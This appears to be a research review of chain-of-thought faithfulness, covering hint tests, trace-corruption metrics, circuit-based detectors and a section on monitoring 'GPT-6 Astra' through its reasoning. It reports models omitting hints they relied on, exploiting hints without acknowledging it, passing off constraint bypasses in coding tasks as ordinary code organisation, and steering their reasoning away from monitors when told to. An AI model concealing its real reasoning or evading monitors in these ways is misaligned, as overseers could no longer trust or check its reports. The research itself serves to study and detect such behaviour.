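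This standard allows a model to use memorized facts. A person who knows by heart that twice 5 is 10 can still conclude that x is 5 because 2x is 10. But the answer must come from the line 2x = 10 rather than straight from the original equation.

However, the standard gives the wrong result when a model has two routes to an answer, either of which is enough. If the model both calculated the 5 from the middle line and recalled it from the equation, it might keep the 5 after losing the line, even though the line had played a part. Similarly, a person with two good reasons for a belief may keep it after losing one of them.

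Some philosophers would also set a higher standard. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguishes inference as an argument, which is a set of propositions, from inference as a psychological transition between beliefs. He has proposed that someone who makes such a transition must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, describes how much of the debate came to focus on this "Taking Condition". Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge we ordinarily think we have, and that we don't need it to understand inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that inference is at its core a transition guided by rules built into a system's architecture.

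If a rule-governed transition is enough for inference, researchers can look for one by checking whether the model halves the number on the right in many equations. If the Taking Condition is correct, they would also have to find something in the model that amounts to taking 2x = 10 as support for x = 5, and show that it contributed to the answer. The first standard seems better for most work on language models because researchers can test it, though a model that met it might still not infer in Boghossian's sense.

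*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation directly to language models. It argues that their outputs systematically lack a proper basis, since models can act correctly while giving faulty explanations, and can diagnose a problem correctly while failing to fix it. But a correct action with a faulty explanation may rest on something the model didn't state. When a correct diagnosis leads to no successful fix, the model has failed to make good use of its conclusion, but the conclusion could still have had a basis. Such cases are a good reason to test for a basis each time, but they don't show that "x = 5" never rests on "2x = 10".

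### Influence between sentences

Step-level methods have a similar gap. They measure how much more likely a later sentence F becomes when the trace contains an earlier sentence S. In their paper on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with ones that cite only a difference in probability. Resampling improves on the usual examples of the second kind because the researcher intervenes on S rather than only observing a correlation. But it doesn't show what happened between the two sentences or what about S mattered.

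A step may follow an earlier one because the model is continuing in the same style. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes how worked examples in a prompt encourage this. Within a trace, one line of algebra could likewise make another more likely, whatever the first line states. Shared subject matter can have a similar effect. A sentence about leading zeros will probably make later sentences on the same subject more common, whether or not they are relevant to the answer.

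Researchers can separate some of these effects with a third version of the sentence, S′, which has the same form as S but different content:

total influence = [P(F | S) − P(F | S′)] + [P(F | S′) − P(F | other sentences)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of content and the right-hand one the effect of form. In the page-numbering problem, the model became 24 percentage points more likely to write that the difference seemed large after stating that it was 89. To use invented figures with the same total, if the model expressed this doubt 34% of the time after "89", 30% of the time after the same sentence with "12", and 10% of the time after other sentences, content would account for 4 points and form for 20. The model would then be expressing doubt mostly because it had just stated a result.

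Even when the content of S affects what the model writes next, the reason may not be that S supports it. If S gave the difference as 911, for example, the model might become more likely to mention emergency calls. The researcher has to compare changes that alter what S supports with changes that don't. *Talking About Large Language Models* notes that an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid whatever P and Q are about. A useful control is therefore to compare arguments about familiar subjects with arguments about invented ones. If the model draws the conclusion only when the subject is familiar, it may be relying more on what usually goes together than on the form of the argument.

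Text can also help a model without supporting its answer. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) cites an experiment in which semantically invalid chains of thought still improved performance on some tasks. The paper proposes calling what models do "inference" in the statistical sense of predicting from the distribution of the training data. In that sense, every next token is an inference, including one that only repeats a common pattern from training.

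### Calculated, recalled or both?

In the running example, resampling the middle line would rarely change its meaning, so a better way to tell these cases apart is to make the question and the middle line conflict.

The score is again the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6", measured just after "so x =". The table gives invented scores for three models that behave identically on the original text. The model that does both adds the two effects.

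| Question | Middle line | Calculated from the line | Recalled from the question | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3 = 13 | 2x = 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2x + 3 = 13 | 2x = 12 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2x + 3 = 15 | 2x = 10 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2x + 3 = 15 | 2x = 12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Changing the text is enough to distinguish the model that calculates from the model that recalls. Measuring the score immediately prevents the model from writing "Wait" and correcting the line, although it may already represent the contradiction internally.

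A score of zero may mean that the model has two routes that push the score in opposite directions, or one route that uses both lines and favors neither. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to examine the components. Because the final vector is a sum, they can measure how much each group of heads and MLP layers adds directly to the score. Contributions of 2 and −2 would suggest two routes, while contributions all close to zero would suggest a single route that favors neither line. Researchers can then patch each group with activations from a run where only the question or only the line is different, to find out which one the group depends on.

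They can make the same measurement on the original text, where the question and the line agree. If each route contributed 2, that would show that both were active when the model actually wrote the 5, which changing the text can't show. This measurement comes closest to solving the problem of the person with two good reasons.

Studying components can also help distinguish two possibilities that the table does not separate. A model that takes its answer to "2x + 3 = 13" from the question may have recalled it or silently subtracted 3 and halved the result. To find out which, a researcher could run the model on "4x + 1 = 13", where subtracting gives 12 and the answer is 3. She would then copy the activations that supposedly hold the 12 into a run on "2x + 3 = 13" in which the model answers immediately. If the model silently calculates, it should halve the 12 and answer 6. If the activations hold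 a finished answer, the model's answer should shift towards 3. If no patch produces a 6, that is some evidence for recall, though she may have patched the wrong activations. Even if a patch does produce a 6, other circuits might also fit the result.

Plans are harder to test because the earlier text rarely determines what the next plan should be. In the base-16 problem, the model proposed converting 66666 to decimal after raising the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. A researcher could change the number to F6666, which has no leading zero because F is 1111 in binary, so 20 bits is the right answer. If the model proposed the conversion just as often, the possible leading zero probably didn't prompt it, and the model may tend to check its results at that point anyway. If it proposed the conversion much less often, the plan would depend on a fact relevant to whether a check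 is needed. Resampling could then find the words at which traces with and without the plan diverge, and a circuit analysis at those words could look for what carries the information about the first digit.

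## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

Few researchers combine editing a trace with analyzing the circuits behind it. Most published figures on faithfulness come from simpler tests, in which researchers add a hint to a question or damage part of a trace, then check what happens to the answer. They usually report the results as faithfulness rates, although many of these tests measure something else.

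### Faithfulness and the properties near it

Reasoning faithfulness is the match between the written reasoning and the process that produced the answer. Five other properties are easy to confuse with it, but a model's solution to 2x + 3 = 13 can have any one of them without being faithful, or be faithful without having it.

| Property | Meaning | How it can come apart from faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
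| Plausibility | The reasoning convinces a reader | The model recalls that x = 5 and adds "2x = 10" because solutions usually have such a line. The text is plausible but unfaithful. |
| Correctness | The steps are true and follow from one another | The model adds the 3 instead of subtracting it, writes "2x = 16", and halves the 16 to get 8. The text is wrong but faithful. |
| Causal relevance | The answer depends on the text | The model silently subtracts 3 and halves the result, then writes out those two steps. The text is accurate, but the answer would have been 5 without it. |
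| Completeness | The text includes everything that affected the answer | The model both calculates and recalls the 5, but writes only the calculation. The text is accurate as far as it goes. |
| Monitorability | A reader, or another model, can tell from the text whether the model did some particular thing | The model writes "the user wants 5, so I'll aim for that", then adds algebra it didn't use. A monitor can tell that the user's answer mattered, although the algebra is unfaithful. |

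Some researchers include several of these properties in their definition of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a chain faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and complete. By that standard, "2x = 16, so x = 8" is unfaithful because it contains a mistake, even if it is how the model got 8. But the chain would still help someone find where the model went wrong, so it seems better to keep correctness separate from faithfulness.

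Causal relevance needs the most care because most tests measure it. In the cosine problem, Haiku divided the user's suggested answer of 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppose it then multiplied the written 0.8 by 5 to get its final answer. Changing the line to 0.6 would change the answer to 3, so the line would be a cause of the answer. But the text presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine, when it came from the user's 4. Editing the line couldn't reveal this, because an edit only tests how the line affects what comes after it.

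### Hints that the trace leaves out

Turpin and others introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the options in a prompt's examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues, and the ordering never appeared in the models' explanations.

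Yanda Chen and others applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more, it still acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

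Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, and an answer key in the question's metadata. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace relied on the hint or merely mentioned it.

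On this measure, 69.7% of the traces were faithful. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were almost unrelated to model size. Faithfulness was highest for hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access (79.4%), and lowest for hints that cited the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

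Some of the switches may have been chance, since each model answered only once under each condition. The sixth hint added no text and moved the wrong answer to the first position. Models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. The claim about an earlier answer produced 650 switches. If 186 of those were also chance, and none of those 186 traces cited the hint, then models cited the hint in about 50% of the switches it caused, instead of 35.5%. Repeated runs, like those Macar and colleagues used, would show how many switches were chance.

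Young also searched the reasoning and the final response separately for keywords referring to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that a response to a multiple-choice question is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, regardless of its content. Either way, a user who sees only the response learns much less than someone who can read the trace.

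The test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. A trace that says "the professor is probably right" passes, even if everything after that sentence is invented. A trace can also fail without containing a false statement, as in the gradual nudging that Macar and colleagues describe.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Other tests change the reasoning but not the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates several with the question of what 5! equals. The full chain expands this as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, calculates 120, and gives that as the answer. In a test called early answering, the researchers cut the chain after the expansion and ask for the answer immediately. In other tests, they change the product to 100, reword the chain, or replace all of it with dots. A model that relies on the content of its chain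 should answer 100 after the mistake and still answer 120 after the rewording.

Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. The improvement from writing a chain didn't seem to come from extra computation alone, or from the exact wording. Rewording part of the chain should have disrupted any code hidden in the wording, but they saw little sign of this. They also reported that larger, more capable models reasoned less faithfully on most tasks.

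That last finding depends on treating a model's reliance on its chain as faithfulness. A larger model can solve more of the questions without a chain, so cutting the chain changes fewer of its answers, even if the chain accurately describes what the model does. Commenters on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the work, raised a version of this problem, with task performance as a confounding variable. The researchers are fairly positive in the post, writing that model-generated reasoning "can be quite faithful" for some combinations of task and model size.

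Early answering can also give a high score to bad reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a trace 1 if the model's answer with the trace differs from its answer without it, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.40 means that the reasoning changed the answer in 40% of attempts. Some of those changes could come from errors that led the model away from a right answer. The paper acknowledges that the test measures whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it was causally influential, and that asking for "only the answer" may change how the model processes the question. Tests that insert mistakes also have the off-policy problem, since a model may notice the edit and correct it.

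### How far confidence falls

A corrupted step may weaken a model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD:

margin = (highest logit for the correct answer − highest logit for any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace|

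S is a constant for each model that reflects how widely its logits usually vary. Suppose, as in the earlier patching example, that "5" leads by 4 after "2x = 10" and trails by 2 after "2x = 12". If S is 1, NLDD is 100 × (4 + 2) / 4 = 150. A score of 50 means the corruption removed half of the lead, and a score above 100 means another token now leads. A negative score means the corruption made the correct answer more likely.

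Ye and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on matching brackets, logical deduction and GSM8K word problems. They used only traces with correct answers, corrupted a step in each, for example by introducing an arithmetic error, and deleted everything after it. DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 both scored above 96 on the word problems. On logical deduction, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6, while Gemma 2 scored −52.5, although it got 99% of the problems right.

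The Gemma result shows that a model can be almost perfectly accurate without needing its chain. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the chain had no effect on Gemma's answer, but in that case the score would be about zero, not −52.5. Damaging the chain did change Gemma's confidence, but in the unexpected direction.

They also report a "reasoning horizon", typically 70–85% of the way through a chain, after which further steps contribute little. They set the horizon at the step with the highest average NLDD, so later steps score lower by definition, but how sharply the scores fall is still informative. They also delete the text after each corrupted step, so the score mixes the effect of the wrong step with the effect of the missing text.

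NLDD measures the proportion of the clean margin that the corruption removes. Ye and colleagues present it as comparable between models because it divides by S, but S is the same for the clean and corrupted margins, so it cancels out of the final formula. The proportion itself allows for differences in the scale of the logits, but it is unstable when the clean margin is small. If a lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 1.9, NLDD is 2,000, and a few such cases could dominate an average. On the word problems, the score also covers only the first token of the answer, so a model that writes numbers one digit at a time could change its answer from 18 to 17 without changing that token.

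### Steps that drive the answer and steps that don't

Corrupting one step may not reveal its contribution if another step supports the same answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the distance between the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. A model might calculate this from the two radii and then check it with coordinates. If a researcher corrupts only the check, the model can still take the answer from the first calculation.

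Zhao and colleagues therefore test each step twice, by making small random changes to the numbers in it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps also altered. After each change, they add "The final result is" and measure the probability of the model's original answer. The True Thinking Score averages the two effects:

score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

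Suppose that when the earlier calculation is intact, the probability of √65/8 is 0.9 whether or not the coordinate check is correct. When the earlier calculation is altered, the probability is 0.7 after a correct check and 0.1 after a corrupted one. The check's effect is 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so its score is the average, 0.3. A test that altered only the check would have given it a score of 0.

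Zhao and colleagues call steps with a low score decorative. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the average score on AIME competition problems was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Self-checks that begin with words such as "Wait" could also be decorative. In one example, they corrupted the steps before a correct self-check, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

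The 2.3% figure understates how much of the text matters. A step can score at most 0.5 if it is enough to produce the answer by itself but isn't needed while the earlier steps are intact. The same limit applies to a step that is needed while the earlier steps are intact but has no effect once they are altered. Only a step with a large effect in both tests can exceed 0.7.

The scores may also be low because the model has to answer immediately. Early in a long solution, it usually can't give the right answer yet, whether or not the latest step is correct. The step then scores close to zero, even if a calculation fifty sentences later uses its result. Bogdan and colleagues' forced-answer method underestimated the importance of plans for a similar reason. A low score is therefore good evidence that a step had little immediate effect on the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model never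 used it.

### Why the scores are not comparable

The same set of traces can give very different faithfulness rates depending on how they are classified. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the 10,276 traces from the hint test. A keyword search classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces without a keyword raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working independently, classified 69.7% as faithful. The results differed most for hints that involved social pressure.

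| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search counted any reference to the professor, while Sonnet looked for signs that the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer. On that hint, only the keywords and panel counted 883 traces as faithful, and only Sonnet counted another two. The method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords and the panel but seventh with Sonnet. Sonnet's stricter question is closer to faithfulness, but Sonnet judges only the text, so it can't observe what the model relied on.

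DeepSeek-R1 has published faithfulness scores of 39% from the 2025 study and 74.8% and 94.8% from Young's data. Young used more explicit hints, which are probably easier for a model to acknowledge, and the version of R1 may also have changed. The increase from 39% to 74.8% therefore doesn't show that R1 became more faithful.

Comparing a hint test with a corruption test is even less meaningful, since a trace can pass one and fail the other. If an unmentioned hint shapes a trace, and the answer depends on that trace, the trace fails the hint test but passes a corruption test. If a model writes "the professor says B" and would answer B whatever the rest of the trace said, the trace passes the hint test but fails a corruption test. The tests also cover different cases, since hint tests use only questions on which the model switched its answer, while Ye and colleagues used only traces that ended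 in the correct answer.

Corruption tests can give conflicting results, so conclusions about how language affects faithfulness can depend on which test is used. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares languages with different amounts of available training text. On knowledge questions, measured faithfulness was higher in languages with less text on all three metrics, whether the researchers added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it. On reasoning questions, paraphrasing showed the same trend on two of the metrics, but early answering showed the opposite trend on all three.

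### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model. Among the 42 medical papers, 38% did. A chain that seems clear but leaves out what influenced a diagnosis could do harm if a doctor relies on it.

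Barez and colleagues base their case partly on hints that models don't mention and partly on traces whose written steps don't support the answer. In one example, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without comment and gets the correct perimeter. The written steps don't produce the 13, so it must have come from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues also point out that transformers process information in many places at once, which a sequence of sentences may not capture. Though they don't require every sentence to match an internal operation, they recommend that researchers keep using chains for communication but check them with causal methods such as activation patching before treating them as explanations.

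Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short account of a distributed process has to leave things out, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the account is false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed in every setting. They then ran other tests on the failed traces. Replacing a trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also trained the model to unlearn individual steps and checked whether the answer it gave without a chain of thought changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the eligible traces had a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

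These results show that many of the failed traces contained something connected to the answer. They don't show that the traces described the process accurately, because both tests measure a kind of dependence. A model can depend on a line that misrepresents how it was produced, as with Haiku's 0.8.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model's account was incomplete. But the figure rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone reading a single trace would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply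 that chance alone would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for two of their hints stayed nearly flat. But a hint that models almost never mention would also produce a flat curve. Lack of space seems unlikely to explain the 2025 results on Claude and R1, where the traces that omitted the hint were longer.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer:

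direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

The model writes the original trace without the hint, and the hinted trace with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original trace and no hint, 0.30 with the original trace and the hint, and 0.45 with the hinted trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces influenced the answers rather than only justifying them afterward.

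This is a good reply to the claim that such traces are only rationalisations after the fact. It doesn't settle whether they are faithful, because a hint can influence the answer through a trace that presents the conclusion as the result of an impartial comparison. Whether leaving out the hint makes a trace unfaithful depends on the claims in the trace. The statement "Here are some points in favour of B" is incomplete if a hint also mattered, but "I would choose B on the evidence alone" is false if the model would have chosen C without the hint.

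Their own hint test was also noisy. The model used to detect traces that mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed most of them. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions. They are right that a missing hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

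Another reply, which Young attributes to Baker and others, is that a chain can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the internal computation, as long as it reveals the behaviour that matters for safety. A chain seems most likely to reveal that behaviour when the task is too hard for the model to complete without writing. A plan that needs many consecutive steps should leave some trace in the text, because only the text can carry results from the model's higher layers back to its lower ones. But a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything about it. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions of this easier kind, so they may provide little evidence about how well a monitor would detect a complicated plan.

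### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give a second model, the monitor, Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and ask it a question about what Astra did. For example, researchers may give Astra a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The score reflects both how often the monitor detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports its absence.

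When the monitor had access only to the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the drop came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A short trace can be faithful, so this part of the drop doesn't show that Astra's reasoning became less accurate.

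However, some of the gap remained. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change. This looks more like a loss of faithfulness. Yet Astra cited the change in its final responses to the same questions more often than Sol did, so a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal more than its final response. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

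Astra is also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling its reasoning when a user tells it to. OpenAI gave the models instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug but still answered correctly, presumably because recalling a name takes no written steps.

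OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which supports the argument that text a model needs for a hard task remains informative. But this argument applies only to tasks a model can't do without writing, and OpenAI reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. A model may therefore be able to do a task without writing even if its predecessor had to write out its reasoning.

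According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to evade them, and Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But if similar declines in monitorability continue in future models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is therefore also investigating ways to monitor a model's activations.

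## Checking written reasoning against the model's internals

Tests that use hints or corrupted traces measure how a model's answers respond to changes in its text, but not what the model computed as it wrote a particular sentence. Some researchers have therefore begun to trace the computation behind each sentence and compare it with the written reasoning. The most direct attempt so far is CIE-Scorer, a detector that Shen and colleagues released in 2026. Given a question and a reasoning trace, it classifies the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

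### How CIE-Scorer works

The first stage chooses a few informative tokens to trace in each sentence. It begins with the model's uncertainty at each token, which the researchers measure by entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at that position. H is zero if the model is certain and high if many tokens are plausible. The researchers discard the tokens with the lowest entropy, replace each of the others with an alternative, and let the model finish the sentence again. They then calculate

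N = λ × (change in the sentence's meaning) + (1 − λ) × (change in the model's next predictions)

where λ sets the balance between the two. After rescaling H and N to run from 0 to 1, they keep the tokens with the highest values of N × (1 + βH), with β set to 0.5.

In the running example, this would probably keep the "2" in "so 2x = 10", where the model might have written "subtract" instead. But it could easily discard the "5", because after "2x = 10, so x =" the model assigns almost all the probability to that token. That would be a problem if the question is where the 5 came from.

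The researchers then build a small attribution graph for each sentence. The last of the chosen tokens is the target, and only features at the chosen positions count as sources. A graph neural network, which combines information along a graph's edges, turns each sentence's graph into a short list of numbers.

These lists go into an internal graph of the whole trace, which has one node per sentence. An external graph has the same nodes, but each one holds the average of the model's layer-15 hidden states over the sentence. A small trained network converts this average to the format used in the internal graph. In both graphs, each sentence connects to the next one and to later sentences with a similar representation.

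The final score is the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two graphs:

distance = min over π of Σ [ α (A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α) |x₁(i) − x₂(k)|² ] π(i,k) π(j,l)

Here x is the content of a node, A is the strength of an edge, and π(i,k) is how strongly sentence i in one graph pairs with sentence k in the other. The formula finds the pairing that makes the graphs most alike and adds up the remaining differences. α sets how much the edges count relative to the nodes. If this total distance is above a threshold, CIE-Scorer classifies the trace as unfaithful.

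The names "internal" and "external" are somewhat misleading. The external graph comes from the model's hidden states, so both graphs describe activations. The method does not work out that "2x = 10, so x = 5" presents the 5 as the result of a calculation and then look for that calculation.

The distance is also learned. Shen and colleagues train the two small networks on traces that people have labelled, with the loss

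loss = distance, if the label is "faithful"

loss = max(0, m − distance), if the label is "unfaithful"

where m is a minimum distance for unfaithful traces. Training pulls the two graphs together for one label and pushes them apart for the other, using whatever differences between the traces make this possible. CIE-Scorer is therefore a trained classifier whose output takes the form of a distance. A large distance doesn't by itself show that the text and the computation disagree.

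### Results on FaithCoT-Bench

The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by much the same team. It collected 1,183 traces from four models on four sets of questions: LogicQA (logic), TruthfulQA (facts that people often get wrong), AQuA (algebra) and HLE-Bio (biomedicine). CIE-Scorer's results cover only the traces from Llama 3.1 8B. The table mostly gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful traces a method finds with the share of the traces it flags that are unfaithful, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

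| Dataset | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | CRV F1 | Best F1 among the other methods compared | Faithful-Judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 60.8 | Out of memory | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 71.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 72.8 | 62.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 79.7 | Out of memory | 76.2 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV, an older circuit-based method that traces every token, and this roughly halved the memory required. It also had the best F1 on all four datasets in the published comparison.

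However, that comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge, a language model that reads the whole trace and had the best results in the original benchmark. Its average F1 on these traces is 73.6, compared with 71.2 for CIE-Scorer, because it does so much better on LogicQA. The two may not have been tested on the same traces, since CIE-Scorer needs some of them for training. If the traces are spread evenly, there are also only about 75 from Llama per dataset, so a gap of a few points could result from a handful of traces.

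It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute, because every version Shen and colleagues tested used them. F1 fell by about 14% on average when they removed the graph neural network, and by about 15% when they chose tokens by entropy alone. A classifier trained on the same labels with only the layer-15 hidden states would be a useful control.

### A wrong step is not an unfaithful step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) introduces CRV, a method for finding mistakes in a model's written reasoning. The method replaces each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, builds an attribution graph for each written step, and reduces the graph to a list of statistics. These describe the model's confidence in its output, how many features are active and how strongly, and the shape of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are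 connected. A classifier then learns which combinations of statistics go with wrong steps.

The researchers labelled steps in arithmetic and true-or-false expressions with both a larger model and a program, and kept only the steps that both labelled the same way. The program checked whether the expression remaining after each step had the same value as the original. For GSM8K, the larger model labelled the steps and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of them.

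CRV had an AUROC of 92.5 on arithmetic, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best alternative scored 76.5. On GSM8K, CRV scored 70.2 and the best alternative 62.6, and to catch 95% of the wrong steps CRV would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on true-or-false expressions, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the statistics about the graph's shape lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9.

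In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote "7 * 14 = 98" without first adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, Llama wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature caused the premature multiplication. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because the researchers describe only one other correction of this kind, and the same feature is presumably active when the model multiplies at the right time.

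Even a perfect error detector would not detect unfaithfulness. If Llama really did multiply 7 by 14, an error detector should flag the line, but a faithfulness detector should pass it. If a model adds a correct line only for show, the error detector should pass it and the faithfulness detector should flag it. The CRV scores in the FaithCoT-Bench comparison come from a classifier retrained on faithfulness labels, so they show only how well the same statistics predict faithfulness.

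### Who decides that a trace is unfaithful?

Shen and colleagues acknowledge in the benchmark paper that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning path directly, so the labels can't be checked against ground truth. Two experts in language-model reasoning read the traces and looked for visible signs of post-hoc reasoning, where the steps justify an answer the model had already reached, and of spurious chains, where the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of cases) and one-sided explanations (20%).

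The experts first labelled each trace separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97. But agreement is to be expected after such discussion, and it doesn't establish that the experts were right about the model.

The labels could be wrong in both directions. Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to get a cosine of 0.8, but a reader could easily have passed that line because it looked like an ordinary result. A reader could also mark a step as skipped in a trace that goes from "2x + 3 = 13" to "x = 5", though the model may have made exactly that jump in one forward pass.

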